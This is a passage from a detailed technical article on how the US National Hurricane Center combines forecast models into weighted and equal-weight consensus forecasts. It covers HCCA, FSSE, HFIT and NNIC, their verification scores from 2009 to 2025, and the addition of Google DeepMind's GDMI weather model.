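| HWFI | HWRF, an older US regional hurricane model |
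| CTCI | COAMPS-TC, the US Navy's regional model, started from the GFS |
| DSHP, LGEM | Statistical intensity models that use forecast conditions around the storm |

DSHP and LGEM forecast only intensity, so HCCA can use at most nine of the 11 models to forecast track. None of the 11 is an AI model, although TVCN and IVCN now each include one.

Unlike FSSE in 2004 and 2005, HCCA does not use NHC's previous official forecast. It therefore lacks any information that forecast could add, which was probably most useful for intensity, but it avoids the feedback loop that including the forecast created in FSSE. HCCA is also easier to compare with the official forecast, because its inputs do not directly include the forecasters' judgement of the storm's future track or strength. They also do not include an average of the other inputs, such as the GUNA consensus that made FSSE's equations degenerate.

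The inputs still overlap a great deal. Eight of the 11 depend on the GFS. GFSI and AEMI are GFS forecasts, the four regional forecasts (HFAI, HFBI, HWFI and CTCI) use GFS data for their starting or boundary conditions, and DSHP and LGEM use GFS forecasts of the storm's surroundings. The other three are the two ECMWF inputs and the UK model. HFAI and HFBI are also versions of the same model. The 11 inputs therefore provide far less information than 11 independent forecasts would, and their collinearity can make regression weights unstable.

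### Weights and input-removal tests

In 2015 the ECMWF model and the GFS ensemble mean had the largest average weights for track in both the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific. The weights for intensity varied more. Simon and colleagues also measured the importance of each input by making retrospective HCCA forecasts for 2011 to 2015 with one input removed at a time and examining how the skill changed.

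Removing the ECMWF model worsened track forecasts the most in both ocean basins, although its effect varied from year to year. For intensity, the most important inputs were HWRF and the version of COAMPS-TC initialized from the GFS. Both are regional models whose finer grids could represent more of a hurricane's inner structure than the global models of the time.

A removal test measures something different from a weight. When the regression loses an input, the weights of the others change to make up for it. They can replace the part of the missing forecast that they already predict, but not the rest. If the missing input had a weight of *aᵢ* and the variance of the part that the others cannot predict is *vᵢ*, the mean squared error on the training data increases by

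*aᵢ*²*vᵢ*.

In the temperature example, each member's forecasts have a variance of 25, and the two have a covariance of 15. The part of either member's forecasts that cannot be predicted from the other's therefore has a variance of 25 − 15²/25 = 16. Removing member 1, which has a weight of 0.6, raises the mean squared error by 0.36 × 16 = 5.76 and the root-mean-square error from 3.38 to 4.14°C. Removing member 2, which has a weight of 0.2, raises the mean squared error by 0.04 × 16 = 0.64 and the root-mean-square error to 3.47°C. Because the increase in mean squared error depends on the square of the weight, it is nine times as large for member 1, whose weight is three times member 2's.

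This may explain why the ECMWF model mattered more than the GFS ensemble mean even though both had large weights. A system with many inputs based on the GFS can replace a lost GFS forecast more easily than a lost ECMWF forecast. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a weight of 0.3 and the same variance, but the other inputs can predict 90 percent of the variance of the GFS ensemble mean and only 70 percent of the ECMWF model's. Removing the ECMWF model would then raise the squared error three times as much as removing the GFS ensemble mean. The ECMWF model's own accuracy must also have contributed, since it was one of the best track models of the period.

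Removing an input can even improve forecasts of new storms, because the regression has one fewer weight to estimate. In the temperature example, member 2 is worth keeping only if the training record contains more than about 17 independent cases. The removal tests were therefore useful for choosing inputs as well as ranking them, and HCCA's developers considered the choice of inputs critical to its skill.

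The year-to-year variation is a reason for caution. A model that helped greatly in one season may have suited that season's storms, or its developers may have changed it since. Franklin had suspected a similar problem with FSSE in 2005.

### Scores in 2015 and 2016

HCCA did well from the start, mainly at short lead times. Penny and colleagues report where it was the most skilful guidance:

| Season | Ocean | Forecast | Lead times at which HCCA led |
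|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Atlantic | Track | 12 to 48 h |
| 2015 | Eastern North Pacific | Intensity | 24 to 72 h |
| 2016 | Eastern North Pacific | Track | 12 to 48 h |

These are three of the eight combinations of season, ocean and forecast type. In the other five, HCCA was competitive with the best guidance. Simon and colleagues also found that its 12- to 48-hour track forecasts in 2016 were especially skilful in both oceans.

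The lead in track forecasts ended at 48 hours both times. FSSE had shown a similar pattern in the 2005 Atlantic season. One likely reason is that the training record contains fewer long forecasts, so their weights are less certain. Errors in long forecasts also depend more on the particular weather pattern, which may not resemble those in the training seasons.

A model can rank first for a season by a small margin that is partly due to chance, especially when many models are compared. The 2015 Atlantic season had only 11 named storms. The eastern North Pacific was much busier that year, so HCCA's lead in intensity forecasts there is based on more storms. Simon and Penny also found that HCCA's performance relative to its inputs and the equal-weight consensus could fluctuate from one forecast to the next, so a low average error over a season didn't mean that forecasters could rely on HCCA in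 each case.

These scores also can't show how much HCCA gained from unequal weights, because the equal-weight consensuses TVCN and IVCN use different inputs from HCCA. Comparing HCCA with the bias-removed mean of its own inputs would be fairer.

### Changes after the first season

NHC made several changes to HCCA's formulation before the 2016 season, so the 2015 and 2016 scores belong to different versions of the method as well as to different storms. The retrospective tests help because they cover five seasons, 2011 to 2015. But developers who choose inputs after seeing the results for those seasons are partly fitting their choices to those storms, so an independent test requires later seasons.

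In 2021 HCCA was still what DeMaria and colleagues call a "quasi-production" model. NHC managed such models itself and evaluated them before moving them to full production. A separate office managed the production models and generally updated them only once a year, apart from urgent fixes. Both types ran on the same US weather supercomputers and provided forecasts to NHC's forecasters in real time. NHC could change HCCA more freely than a production model, but HCCA received less support.

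Ben Trabing later took over the work. On a web page titled *HCCA*, Trabing describes rewriting the program in Python and moving it to the operational guidance suite. Trabing also led updates to the training data and tested new models as possible inputs.

HCCA's inputs have changed as new models have become available. HWRF, which had been one of the two most important inputs for intensity, is still on the 2026 list, but HFAI and HFBI have joined it. Both are versions of HAFS, which became operational in 2023 as the intended successor to HWRF. An equal-weight consensus can add a new model as soon as forecasters trust it, but HCCA needs the model's past forecasts, or reruns of it on earlier storms, to calculate its weight by regression.

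A smaller change concerns the ECMWF ensemble mean. *A Foundation Model for the Earth System* (2024), which introduced the AI weather model Aurora, lists it as EMNI among HCCA's inputs for an earlier season, but the 2026 list has EMN2. In NHC's labels, a final 2 marks a forecast adjusted from a 12-hour-old run, while a final I normally marks one adjusted from a six-hour-old run. The ensemble finishes later than ECMWF's single run, so NHC may have preferred an older forecast that arrives reliably to a newer one that is often late. HCCA's weights would then be trained on forecasts of the same age as those available in real time.

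HCCA still runs only to 120 hours, while NHC's equal-weight consensuses extend to 168. Few storms last long enough to provide seven-day training cases. DeMaria and colleagues found that only about 27 percent of Atlantic best-track points still had a tropical or post-tropical cyclone seven days later, so they rejected a seven-day version of the CLIPER5 regression. The shortage would also affect HCCA, because it must estimate a weight for each input as well as a bias.

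### Fitting each forecast hour separately

*The Hurricane Track Fit Consensus Model for Improving Hurricane Forecasting* (2022) describes the Hurricane Track Fit model (HFIT) as closest to HCCA in method but with a different formulation. HFIT fits past model tracks to the observed storm positions and creates a separate consensus for each forecast hour. It can therefore correct each model's bias at 72 hours, for example, without using that model's biases at earlier hours.

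This addresses the weakness of increments described earlier. In that example, two models were equally accurate in every 12-hour change, but their errors after 72 hours were 73 and 180 kilometres. If the two models' errors are unrelated, a regression on increments gives the models equal weights, and the combined 72-hour position has an error of 97 kilometres. A fit to the 72-hour positions gives the first model a weight of 0.86 and the second 0.14, which reduces the error to 68 kilometres.

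Fitting the weights separately at each lead time can distort the storm's motion. Suppose one model puts a storm at 75°W after 60 hours and 76°W after 72, and another puts it at 79°W and then 80°W. Both move the storm 1 degree west. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4 at 60 hours but 0.4 and 0.6 at 72, the combined forecast moves it 1.8 degrees, from 76.6 to 78.4°W. With increments, any weights that sum to one would move the storm exactly 1 degree. A developer using separate fits needs weights that change smoothly with lead time, or has to smooth the track afterwards.

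HFIT has five inputs: the GFS, the GFS ensemble mean, the ECMWF model, HWRF and TVCA, the Atlantic version of NHC's equal-weight track consensus. Including TVCA gives some weight to models that are not separate inputs. If TVCA averages six models and has a weight of 0.6, each of the six has a weight of 0.1 through it. The regression can adjust the weights of the models that are also separate inputs. If it gives TVCA a weight of one and the others zero, the result is TVCA, apart from any bias correction. The squared error of an ordinary least-squares fit could therefore not exceed TVCA's on the training data, but its forecasts of new storms could still be worse.

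The overlap between TVCA and its members also makes the weights harder to interpret, although the paper lists "interpretable coefficients" among the model's advantages. A low weight for the ECMWF model, for example, would not mean that it had little influence, because it would also contribute through TVCA.

Cross-validation on the Atlantic seasons of 2014 to 2021 gave these reductions in track error:

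| Compared with | 24 h | 72 h |
|---|---|---|
| GFS | 18.5% | 23% |
| ECMWF model | 15.6% | 15% |
| Official forecast | 8.1% | 7.5% |

HFIT also had smaller errors than its other inputs, including TVCA. The comparison with TVCA is the most important for judging the fitted weights. If TVCA beat the ECMWF model in these seasons by as much as GUNA beat its best member from 2001 to 2003, HFIT's errors would be about 6 percent smaller than TVCA's at 24 hours and 4 to 5 percent smaller at 72 hours. This is a rough estimate because the models and storms were different.

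The official forecast is a weaker benchmark at 24 hours than it may appear, because GUNA beat it by a similar margin in 2005 without any fitting. GUNA had no such lead at 72 hours, so HFIT's 7.5 percent reduction there is more impressive.

Cross-validation can also overstate how well a method would perform in real use, because the training data can include later seasons and, depending on the design, other forecasts of the same storm. A stricter test is to fix the weights before a season begins. The paper reports that HFIT performed successfully in real time during the 2022 season, but one season is too little data to establish how large its advantage is.

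### A neural network for intensity

NHC also runs the Neural Network Intensity Consensus (NNIC), which replaces linear regression with a neural network. According to DeMaria and colleagues, it was NHC's first attempt to forecast intensity changes with machine learning. Mark DeMaria and Matthew Onderlinde presented the approach at a conference in May 2021 in the paper *A New Framework for Statistical-Dynamical Tropical Cyclone Intensity Forecast Models*.

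NNIC combines four intensity forecasts, from DSHP, LGEM, HWRF and the GFS, with five predictors that describe the storm and its environment. One predictor is vertical wind shear, the change in wind between the lower and upper atmosphere, which tends to weaken hurricanes. The network has three layers. In such a network, each unit applies a simple non-linear function to a weighted sum of its inputs, and later layers combine the results. Training adjusts the weights until the predicted changes in intensity are close to those in past storms.

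The non-linear step lets the correction depend on conditions. Suppose a model has no bias when wind shear is 10 or 20 knots but forecasts storms 10 knots too strong when shear is 30 knots. If these conditions are equally common, its average bias is 3.3 knots. Subtracting that average makes the forecast 3.3 knots too weak at low and moderate shear and leaves it 6.7 knots too strong at high shear. A straight-line correction based on shear reduces the largest error to 3.3 knots. A unit that outputs zero when shear is 20 knots or less, and the excess over 20 when it is higher, can remove the whole error.

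Such a network can also change how much a particular model affects the forecast in different conditions, which HCCA's fixed weights cannot do. But training data are scarce, so it may fit patterns that occurred by chance in the training storms. One research network uses 12 inputs to predict the likely range of error in the average of the same four intensity models. With hidden layers of 15 and 10 units and three outputs, it has 388 adjustable numbers. For 48-hour forecasts in the eastern and central Pacific, its developers had 1,961 training cases from eight seasons, about five per adjustable number, and many came from the same storms. To limit overfitting, they stopped training when results on separate cases no longer improved.

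That network's developers could not simply add older seasons, because the models change nearly every year. They also left out COAMPS-TC and HMON, which had no consistent record back to 2013. Similar limits may explain NNIC's short list of inputs, which in June 2026 still included HWRF but neither version of HAFS. Changing an input would mean retraining NNIC on past forecasts from the new model.

NHC also runs the Neural Network Intensity Baseline (NNIB), an equal-weight average of NNIC's four input models. Because both use the same input models, any difference in their errors on a homogeneous set of forecasts comes from the network and its storm predictors. Part of that difference could come from simple bias removal.

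## How weighted and equal-weight consensus have scored at the National Hurricane Center

After each season, NHC publishes a report on the average errors of its official forecasts and the main models. These reports are the best available test of fitted weights because they compare the weighted methods with the equal-weight averages that forecasters use. The models made every forecast in real time, so later storms could not influence the weights. The comparisons are also homogeneous, meaning that each one scores all the models on the same set of forecast cases.

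### FSSE in 2009 and 2010

The 2009 Atlantic season was quiet, with only 144 official forecasts. Franklin (2010), in *2009 National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report*, scored FSSE against the equal-weight TVCN, which then had a pool of seven models. He also scored TVCC, a version of TVCN corrected for the models' biases and therefore close to the bias-removed mean that many earlier tests left out. Their track errors in nautical miles were:

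| Atlantic 2009 | 24 h | 48 h | 72 h | 120 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSSE | 37.2 | 60.3 | 81.2 | 198.2 |
| TVCN (equal weights) | 38.0 | 72.2 | 107.8 | 241.1 |
| TVCC (bias-corrected TVCN) | 45.0 | 89.9 | 127.9 | 355.3 |
| Cases | 56 | 39 | 27 | 10 |

FSSE beat TVCN at every lead time except 12 hours, with a margin of 16 percent at 48 hours and 25 percent at 72. From 24 to 72 hours it had the smallest error of any model. But much of the evidence comes from one storm, Hurricane Bill, which supplied 24 of the 49 official forecasts that NHC could score at 72 hours and 16 of the 22 at 120 hours.

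In 2009, TVCC did worse than TVCN, the average it was meant to improve. NHC's official five-day positions had fallen on average 49 miles north of the storm in the previous five seasons, but that year they fell 202 miles to the south, as did TVCN's. TVCC's fell 329 miles to the south. If the models' earlier biases resembled those of the official forecasts, subtracting them would have pushed TVCC's forecasts farther south.

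FSSE avoided this mistake, with a 72-hour bias of 14 miles, compared with 60 for TVCN and 91 for TVCC. Simple bias removal therefore can't explain FSSE's success in 2009. Its unequal weights may explain it, but so may its members, which in earlier years had included NHC's previous official forecast.

The next season was busier, and FSSE's lead nearly disappeared. According to figures in *2010 National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi and Franklin, 2011), FSSE and TVCN were within 2 percent of each other in the Atlantic up to 72 hours. FSSE was 3 percent better at 96 hours and 8 percent better at 120 hours, where there were 54 cases.

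In the eastern North Pacific, TVCN was the best consensus in both years. In 2010, FSSE's 120-hour error there was 166 miles and TVCN's was 108, but the sample had only 13 cases. Franklin notes that combining models has traditionally helped more there than in the Atlantic, which makes the equal-weight average harder to beat.

TVCC had a larger error than TVCN at all seven lead times, in both oceans and in both years. These 28 results are strong evidence that biases from past seasons were a poor guide to new ones, although the results are not independent. Franklin says such corrections are difficult because there are too few past cases, the weather varies too much, and the models change too often. Cangialosi and Franklin repeat these reasons a year later, but neither report tests which matters most.

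### HCCA and FSSE in recent seasons

Forecasters see the consensus before they issue the official forecast, so the official forecast can improve as the consensus does. In 2011 the official forecast did about as well as the equal-weight TVCA or better (Cangialosi and Franklin, 2012, *2011 National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report*). In 2017 the official Atlantic track forecasts set accuracy records at every lead time, but the consensus models still slightly beat them (Cangialosi, 2018, *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report 2017 Hurricane Season*). They did so again at some lead times in 2018 (Cangialosi, 2019, *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report 2018 Hurricane Season*). The 2017 and 2018 results group the consensus models together, so they don't show whether HCCA or TVCA was more accurate.

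*National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report 2024 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi and Martinez, 2025) shows that HCCA, a weighted consensus, had a smaller Atlantic track error than TVCA, an equal-weight consensus, at seven of eight lead times. At 72 hours, TVCA was better by 0.3 miles. HCCA's advantage was 3 percent at 48 hours (45.0 miles against 46.4) and reached its maximum of 5 percent at 96 hours.

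GFEX, a simple average of the GFS and ECMWF models, had about the same skill that season as HCCA, FSSE and TVCA. So did TVDG, which gives double weight to the GFS, ECMWF and UK models. A regression can add little when the leading global models are all performing well.

HCCA's lead was much larger in 2025. Cangialosi and colleagues give these Atlantic track errors, in nautical miles:

| Atlantic 2025 | 24 h | 48 h | 72 h | 96 h | 120 h |
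|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCCA | 31.3 | 52.5 | 87.4 | 118.4 | 162.4 |
| FSSE | 35.0 | 58.5 | 95.7 | 145.9 | 229.3 |
| TVCA (equal weights) | 36.2 | 60.1 | 98.8 | 139.6 | 189.7 |
| Official forecast | 31.1 | 49.2 | 81.4 | 113.9 | 168.5 |
| Cases | 170 | 135 | 103 | 78 | 59 |

The official 48-hour error is lower here than the full-season figure of 53.4 miles because the comparison is homogeneous, meaning it includes only cases that every model forecast. For example, it omits the first two storms, which came before Google DeepMind's model was available.

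HCCA's errors were 11 to 15 percent smaller than TVCA's at every lead time. FSSE was 3 to 6 percent better than TVCA up to 72 hours, but 5 percent worse at 96 hours and 21 percent worse at 120. The official forecast beat all three up to 96 hours, and HCCA narrowly beat it at 120.

The GFS's large errors probably explain much of HCCA's lead. At 120 hours, the GFS's error was 362 miles, about twice the ECMWF model's 175. Six of TVCA's nine models that year were the GFS itself or regional models that use its data, so an equal-weight average gave about two thirds of its weight to forecasts that could share the GFS's errors. HCCA could give the ECMWF model more weight, as it had in 2015.

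The same failure may have hurt FSSE. In 2024 the GFS was slightly better than the ECMWF model at 120 hours (158 miles against 164), so weights based on recent seasons could have favoured the GFS just before it did badly. This is a guess, because FSSE's current members and weights are not public. Franklin suggested that a similar reversal caused FSSE's poor long-range tracks in 2005.

Longer samples are less favourable to HCCA. Over the three Atlantic seasons from 2023 to 2025, HCCA, FSSE and TVCA were the best track models, and TVCA was slightly better than the other two at the longer lead times. TVCA was also better than HCCA at those lead times from 2022 to 2024.

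The earlier seasons must have outweighed HCCA's success in 2025. At 120 hours, HCCA led by an average of 4 miles over 79 cases in 2024 and 27 miles over 59 cases in 2025, which adds up to about 1,900 miles across all cases. If the three-year comparison used roughly the same cases, and 2023 supplied another 100, TVCA must have led by more than 19 miles per forecast in 2023 to come out ahead. A few badly forecast storms can produce a swing of this size. Cangialosi and colleagues report that large errors for Philippe in 2023 raise NHC's own multi-year averages.

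In the eastern Pacific in 2025, HCCA beat the equal-weight TVCE at every forecast time except 12 hours. Its lead was largest, at 10 to 11 percent, from 60 to 96 hours. At 120 hours, over 49 cases, the errors were 121.3 miles for HCCA, 128.3 for TVCE and 128.6 for FSSE. The official forecast beat all three, with an error of 111.9 miles. FSSE was the better of the two weighted methods there in 2024, when it outperformed the official forecasts and HCCA and TVCE generally did not.

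### How often the weighted methods won

The table shows the number of lead times at which each weighted method had a smaller average error than the equal-weight consensus. That consensus is TVCN, TVCA or TVCE for track and IVCN for intensity.

| Method and season | Ocean | Track | Intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSSE 2009 | Atlantic | 6 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| FSSE 2010 | Atlantic | 5 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| FSSE 2010 | Eastern Pacific | 1 of 7 | Best model to 48 h |
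| FSSE 2025 | Atlantic | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| FSSE 2025 | Eastern Pacific | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| HCCA 2024 | Atlantic | 7 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| HCCA 2025 | Atlantic | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| HCCA 2025 | Eastern Pacific | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

For track, HCCA won 22 of 24 comparisons and lost the other two by less than half a mile. FSSE won 23 of 37. HCCA's wins are not independent, because forecasts at different lead times cover the same storms. A method that does well at 48 hours in a season will usually do well at 60 hours too. Counted by season and ocean, HCCA has three wins out of three. If the methods compared were equally good, HCCA would still win all three one time in eight.

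### Intensity

The consensus models are much closer together for intensity. In the 2025 Atlantic season, their 48-hour errors were 14.2 knots for FSSE, 14.5 for the neural network NNIC, 14.9 for HCCA and 15.0 for IVCN, compared with 13.1 for the official forecast. Neither HCCA nor IVCN was clearly better that season, since HCCA had the smaller error at four lead times and the larger error at four, and the two were never more than 0.7 knots apart.

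HCCA did better in the eastern Pacific, where it beat IVCN by 0.2 to 1.4 knots at every lead time in 2025. Its largest margin was at 24 hours, when its error was 7.2 knots and IVCN's was 8.6. NNIC had the smallest errors of any consensus from 36 to 96 hours.

At five days the weighted methods have often done worse than the plain average. These are the 120-hour intensity errors in knots:

| Season | FSSE | HCCA | IVCN | Cases |
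|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic 2009 | 23.1 | – | 16.9 | 16 |
| Atlantic 2010 | 20.0 | – | 15.5 | 78 |
| Atlantic 2024 | – | 14.8 | 12.2 | 79 |
| Atlantic 2025 | 21.6 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 59 |
| Eastern Pacific 2025 | 20.2 | 14.1 | 14.3 | 49 |

FSSE did worse in all four of its comparisons, three of them by more than 4 knots. Results from the three-year samples are similar. In the Atlantic from 2023 to 2025, FSSE was strong at short lead times, but its skill fell sharply after 60 hours. In the eastern Pacific, its skill dropped at 96 and 120 hours. HCCA's skill also declined at those lead times in the eastern Pacific from 2022 to 2024, while IVCN and NNIC remained among the best.

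In 2009, FSSE's 96-hour intensity forecasts had an average error of 22.8 knots, compared with 17.7 for IVCN. A poor bias correction doesn't explain this result, because FSSE's forecasts were on average only 0.2 knots too high, while IVCN's were 5.8 knots too high. FSSE missed by more in both directions, as one would expect from badly estimated weights, although a different set of member models could have the same effect. In 2010, bias did contribute to FSSE's larger error at 120 hours, when its forecasts were on average 5.8 knots too low and IVCN's were 0.9 knots too high.

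HCCA's bias correction did little in the 2024 Atlantic season. At 48 hours, HCCA's intensity forecasts were 5.4 knots too low on average, and IVCN's were 5.8 knots too low. The season had 34 episodes of rapid intensification, nearly twice the average of the previous ten years, so the models underestimated storms more than usual. Corrections based on more ordinary seasons could not have accounted for this. NHC's forecasters could see the storms strengthening, and their forecasts were only 2.4 knots too low.

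Forecasters have kept an advantage over the models in predicting rapid intensification. NHC scores these forecasts with the critical success index, the number of correct forecasts divided by the total of correct forecasts, misses and false alarms. From 2023 to 2025, the official forecasts had a higher index than any of the guidance in both oceans and correctly predicted a larger share of the episodes.

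### How much a season's scores can prove

The sample size depends on how active the season is. NHC issued 144 Atlantic forecasts in 2009 and 240 in 2025, but 597 in 2020 (Cangialosi, 2021, *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report 2020 Hurricane Season*). Even in a busy year, a few long-lived storms supply much of the five-day (120-hour) sample. In 2024, Hurricane Beryl supplied 23 of the 79 Atlantic cases and Ernesto supplied 12.

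The reports give no significance tests for the differences between consensus models, even where Franklin writes that an equal-weight average did "significantly better" than FSSE for intensity in 2009. Readers can't easily run their own tests, because they would need the errors of individual forecasts and would have to account for the correlation of those errors within each storm.

A rough calculation shows how much the correlation matters. In the 2025 Atlantic season, HCCA beat TVCA by 7.6 miles at 48 hours over 135 cases. Suppose the difference between the two methods' errors has a standard deviation of 25 miles across forecasts. If the cases were independent, the standard error of the average difference would be 2.2 miles, and HCCA's lead would be 3.5 times as large, far more than chance would normally produce. If the 135 cases came from ten storms of equal length, and the differences within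 each storm had a correlation of 0.5, they would be equivalent to about 19 independent cases. The standard error would then be 5.8 miles and HCCA's lead 1.3 times as large, which chance could easily produce.

Even a real difference in accuracy could come from the methods' different inputs instead of their weights. In 2024 TVCA included both versions of HAFS but not the mean of the GFS ensemble, and HCCA did the reverse. The ensemble mean had a smaller 120-hour error (153 miles) than either version of HAFS (177 and 202 miles), so HCCA's 4-mile lead over TVCA at that forecast time could easily have come from its choice of models.

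NHC also uses past errors to choose the members of its equal-weight averages. Cangialosi and Franklin explain that the US Navy's global model had made TVCN worse in the Atlantic for several seasons but better in the eastern Pacific, so for 2011 NHC created TVCA without the Navy model and TVCE with it. By 2024 the two had the same nine members. Comparing FSSE in 2009 with HCCA in 2025 therefore means comparing different weighted methods, each measured against a different average in a different season.

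### Why long lead times may be harder for fitted weights

FSSE's five-day intensity forecasts have remained weak through many changes of models, which suggests that the weakness is not due to chance. It may come from a shortage of five-day training cases. From 2020 to 2024, NHC could score 1,824 official Atlantic forecasts at 12 hours but only 531 at 120 hours, so weights for 120 hours have a larger estimation error. The few storms that last five days also tend to be strong and over the open ocean, and weights that suit them may not suit the next season's storms.

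This explanation is an inference, because NHC's reports don't test whether more training cases would remove the weakness. Results from NNIC, which also learns from past storms, offer some support. In the eastern Pacific in 2025, its 120-hour intensity error was 19.0 knots, almost 5 knots more than IVCN's, although its errors were smaller than IVCN's at every shorter lead time.

The track scores fit the explanation less well. In 2025, HCCA beat TVCA by as much at 96 and 120 hours as at shorter lead times, and FSSE's advantage in the Atlantic in 2010 was largest at 120 hours. In a season when one group of models fails badly, even rough weights can be better than equal ones.

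### Consistency from one forecast to the next

NHC also measures how much each forecast changes from one six-hour cycle to the next. An emergency manager deciding on an evacuation four days ahead needs an accurate track that does not swing back and forth between stretches of coast. Cangialosi and colleagues compared track error and consistency at around 96 and 120 hours for 2023 to 2025. The official forecasts had smaller errors and were more consistent than HCCA in both oceans.

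The official forecasts were also more consistent than the equal-weight averages, but TVCA was about as accurate as the official forecast in the Atlantic, and TVCE was as accurate or slightly more accurate in the eastern Pacific. The comparison doesn't include FSSE, whose developers had listed consistency as one of its strengths.

Forecasters can probably achieve this because they start from their previous forecast and need not follow every change in the models. For example, if successive model runs put a storm's Friday position at 0, 60, 10 and 50 miles east of a reference point, the position changes by an average of 50 miles per cycle. A forecaster who moves only halfway towards each new run would forecast 0, 30, 20 and 35 miles, an average change of about 18 miles. However, this forecaster responds more slowly when the change is real. If the models move 60 miles east and stay there, the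 forecast is still 15 miles behind after two cycles.

HCCA calculates each forecast from the latest inputs alone, so it has no such memory. Unequal weights could also make it less steady than a plain average of the same models. If nine models each independently shift a storm's five-day position by a typical 60 miles per cycle, their plain average typically shifts by 20 miles. If a regression instead gives two of the models weights of 0.4 and 0.3, three others 0.1 each and the rest zero, the combined position shifts by about 32 miles. Real models share data, so their shifts are partly correlated and the difference would be smaller.

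## Adding AI weather models to a consensus

Until 2025, NHC's consensus forecasts combined only physics-based and statistical models. That season, NHC began using AI weather models in real-time operations. One of them, GDMI (the adjusted mean of Google DeepMind's ensemble), had smaller track errors than any consensus at most lead times.

A physics-based model solves equations to find the next state of the atmosphere, while an AI weather model uses a neural network. Developers train the network to predict what happened next in reanalyses, which are reconstructions of past global weather. Both types start from the current state of the atmosphere, but the AI model needs far less computing. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett explains that the two types make different kinds of errors, which is what a consensus needs from a new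 member. They are not fully independent, however, because physics-based models help produce both the reanalyses and the starting states.

### A very good member with a short record

An equal-weight average makes poor use of a member that is much better than the others. In the 2025 Atlantic season, the average 72-hour track error was 66.5 nautical miles for GDMI and 98.8 for the equal-weight consensus TVCA. Suppose GDMI joins five other members whose average is as accurate as TVCA, and the errors of GDMI and that average have a correlation of 0.5. If the seasonal figures are treated as root-mean-square errors, giving GDMI an equal weight of one sixth would produce an error of about 88 nautical miles. The best weight for GDMI would be 0.85, which would reduce the error to about 65.

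Regression could find such a weight only from a long enough record. In 2025 NHC could compare GDMI with the other models in only 59 Atlantic cases at 120 hours. Like the 60 forecasts from six storms in the earlier example, these might be worth only about 11 independent cases. GDMI's average error of 173 miles implies a standard deviation of roughly 138 miles in each direction. With 11 independent cases, the standard error of its estimated bias would be about 42 miles, so a true bias of 40 miles would be hard to distinguish from chance.

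Shrinkage, the usual protection against badly estimated weights, pulls the weights towards equality. A strong penalty would therefore keep GDMI's weight near one sixth even if a much larger weight would improve the consensus forecast.

Rerunning an AI model on past storms takes little computing time and could lengthen the record. EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026) cites a test of Google DeepMind's cyclone model on storms from 2023 and 2024. The average five-day track error was 230 kilometres, compared with 370 for ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Adding two such seasons to 2025 would give a regression three seasons of forecasts.

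The rerun storms may have been in the AI model's training data. If so, the model will make smaller errors on them than on new storms, and its bias may look close to zero. Suppose its error is 50 miles on storms it trained on and 70 on new ones, while an older consensus has an error of 80 on both, and the correlation between their errors is 0.5 in both cases. Weights based on the reruns would be 0.90 for the AI model and 0.10 for the consensus, instead of the correct 0.63 and 0.37. On new storms, those weights would give an error of 67 miles, compared with 64 for the correct weights and 65 for a plain average.

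According to the National Hurricane Center, GDMI was trained on reanalyses and best tracks from 1979 to 2018, then fine-tuned on ECMWF's operational analyses. Reruns of storms up to 2018 would therefore be unsuitable. The Center's description doesn't include the years used for fine-tuning, so reruns of storms from 2019 onward may also be unsuitable.

Upgrades can also make the record out of date. By September 2026, Google DeepMind was running a newer, experimental ensemble with 64 members instead of GDMI's 50, and the new ensemble would need its own reruns.

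### GDMI's scores in 2025

Cangialosi and colleagues give these track errors, in nautical miles, for GDMI and NHC's weighted consensus HCCA:

| 2025 season | 24 h | 48 h | 72 h | 96 h | 120 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, GDMI | 26.4 | 41.4 | 66.5 | 111.7 | 173.1 |
| Atlantic, HCCA | 31.3 | 52.5 | 87.4 | 118.4 | 162.4 |
| Eastern Pacific, GDMI | 27.5 | 38.7 | 45.3 | 56.7 | 87.3 |
| Eastern Pacific, HCCA | 26.3 | 43.2 | 57.3 | 81.5 | 121.3 |

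In the Atlantic, GDMI's error was 24 percent smaller than HCCA's at 72 hours but 7 percent larger at 120. In the eastern Pacific, HCCA was slightly better for the first day, but GDMI's error was 28 percent smaller at 120 hours. The 120-hour results come from only 59 cases in the Atlantic and 49 in the eastern Pacific, so the difference between the oceans may be partly chance. The comparisons also leave out the season's first two Atlantic storms and first five eastern Pacific storms.

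From 48 to 72 hours, GDMI's errors were 16 to 18 percent smaller than those of the official Atlantic forecasts, which is a large margin over forecasters who could consult GDMI themselves. Cangialosi and colleagues nevertheless describe its advantage from 12 to 72 hours as slight.

GDMI's lead in intensity was less consistent. In the Atlantic it beat HCCA from 36 to 96 hours, with an error of 12.3 knots at 48 hours compared with HCCA's 14.9. In the eastern Pacific HCCA was better at all eight lead times. NHC's Atlantic figures show that GDMI beat NHC's official intensity forecasts at three of eight lead times in 2025 and tied at one, although Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) credits it with beating them at most lead times.

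The same contrast appeared in the forecasts for Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica as a Category 5 storm in October 2025. Reinhart, in *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*, ranks GDMI first for Melissa's track, as accurate as the official forecast or slightly more accurate, and far more accurate than every other individual model. For intensity, the official forecasts had smaller errors than all the guidance at lead times up to 96 hours.

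### When GDMI joined NHC's consensus forecasts

The consensus forecasts that GDMI beat in 2025 did not include it. In April 2026, NHC and CIRA, a research institute at Colorado State University, were still working to add Google DeepMind's model to the equal-weight consensuses and to HCCA, according to CIRA's *New Publication* (2026).

By early June 2026, the National Hurricane Center (NHC) listed GDMI as one of six members of TVCN and one of eight members of IVCN, but not yet as an input to HCCA. A later version of the list, online by 22 October, adds GDMI as HCCA's twelfth input. Both versions are dated 1 June, so they don't show exactly when NHC added GDMI to HCCA's entry, and NHC may have started using GDMI in HCCA before it updated the list. None of the other six AI models on the list belongs to any consensus whose members NHC discloses.

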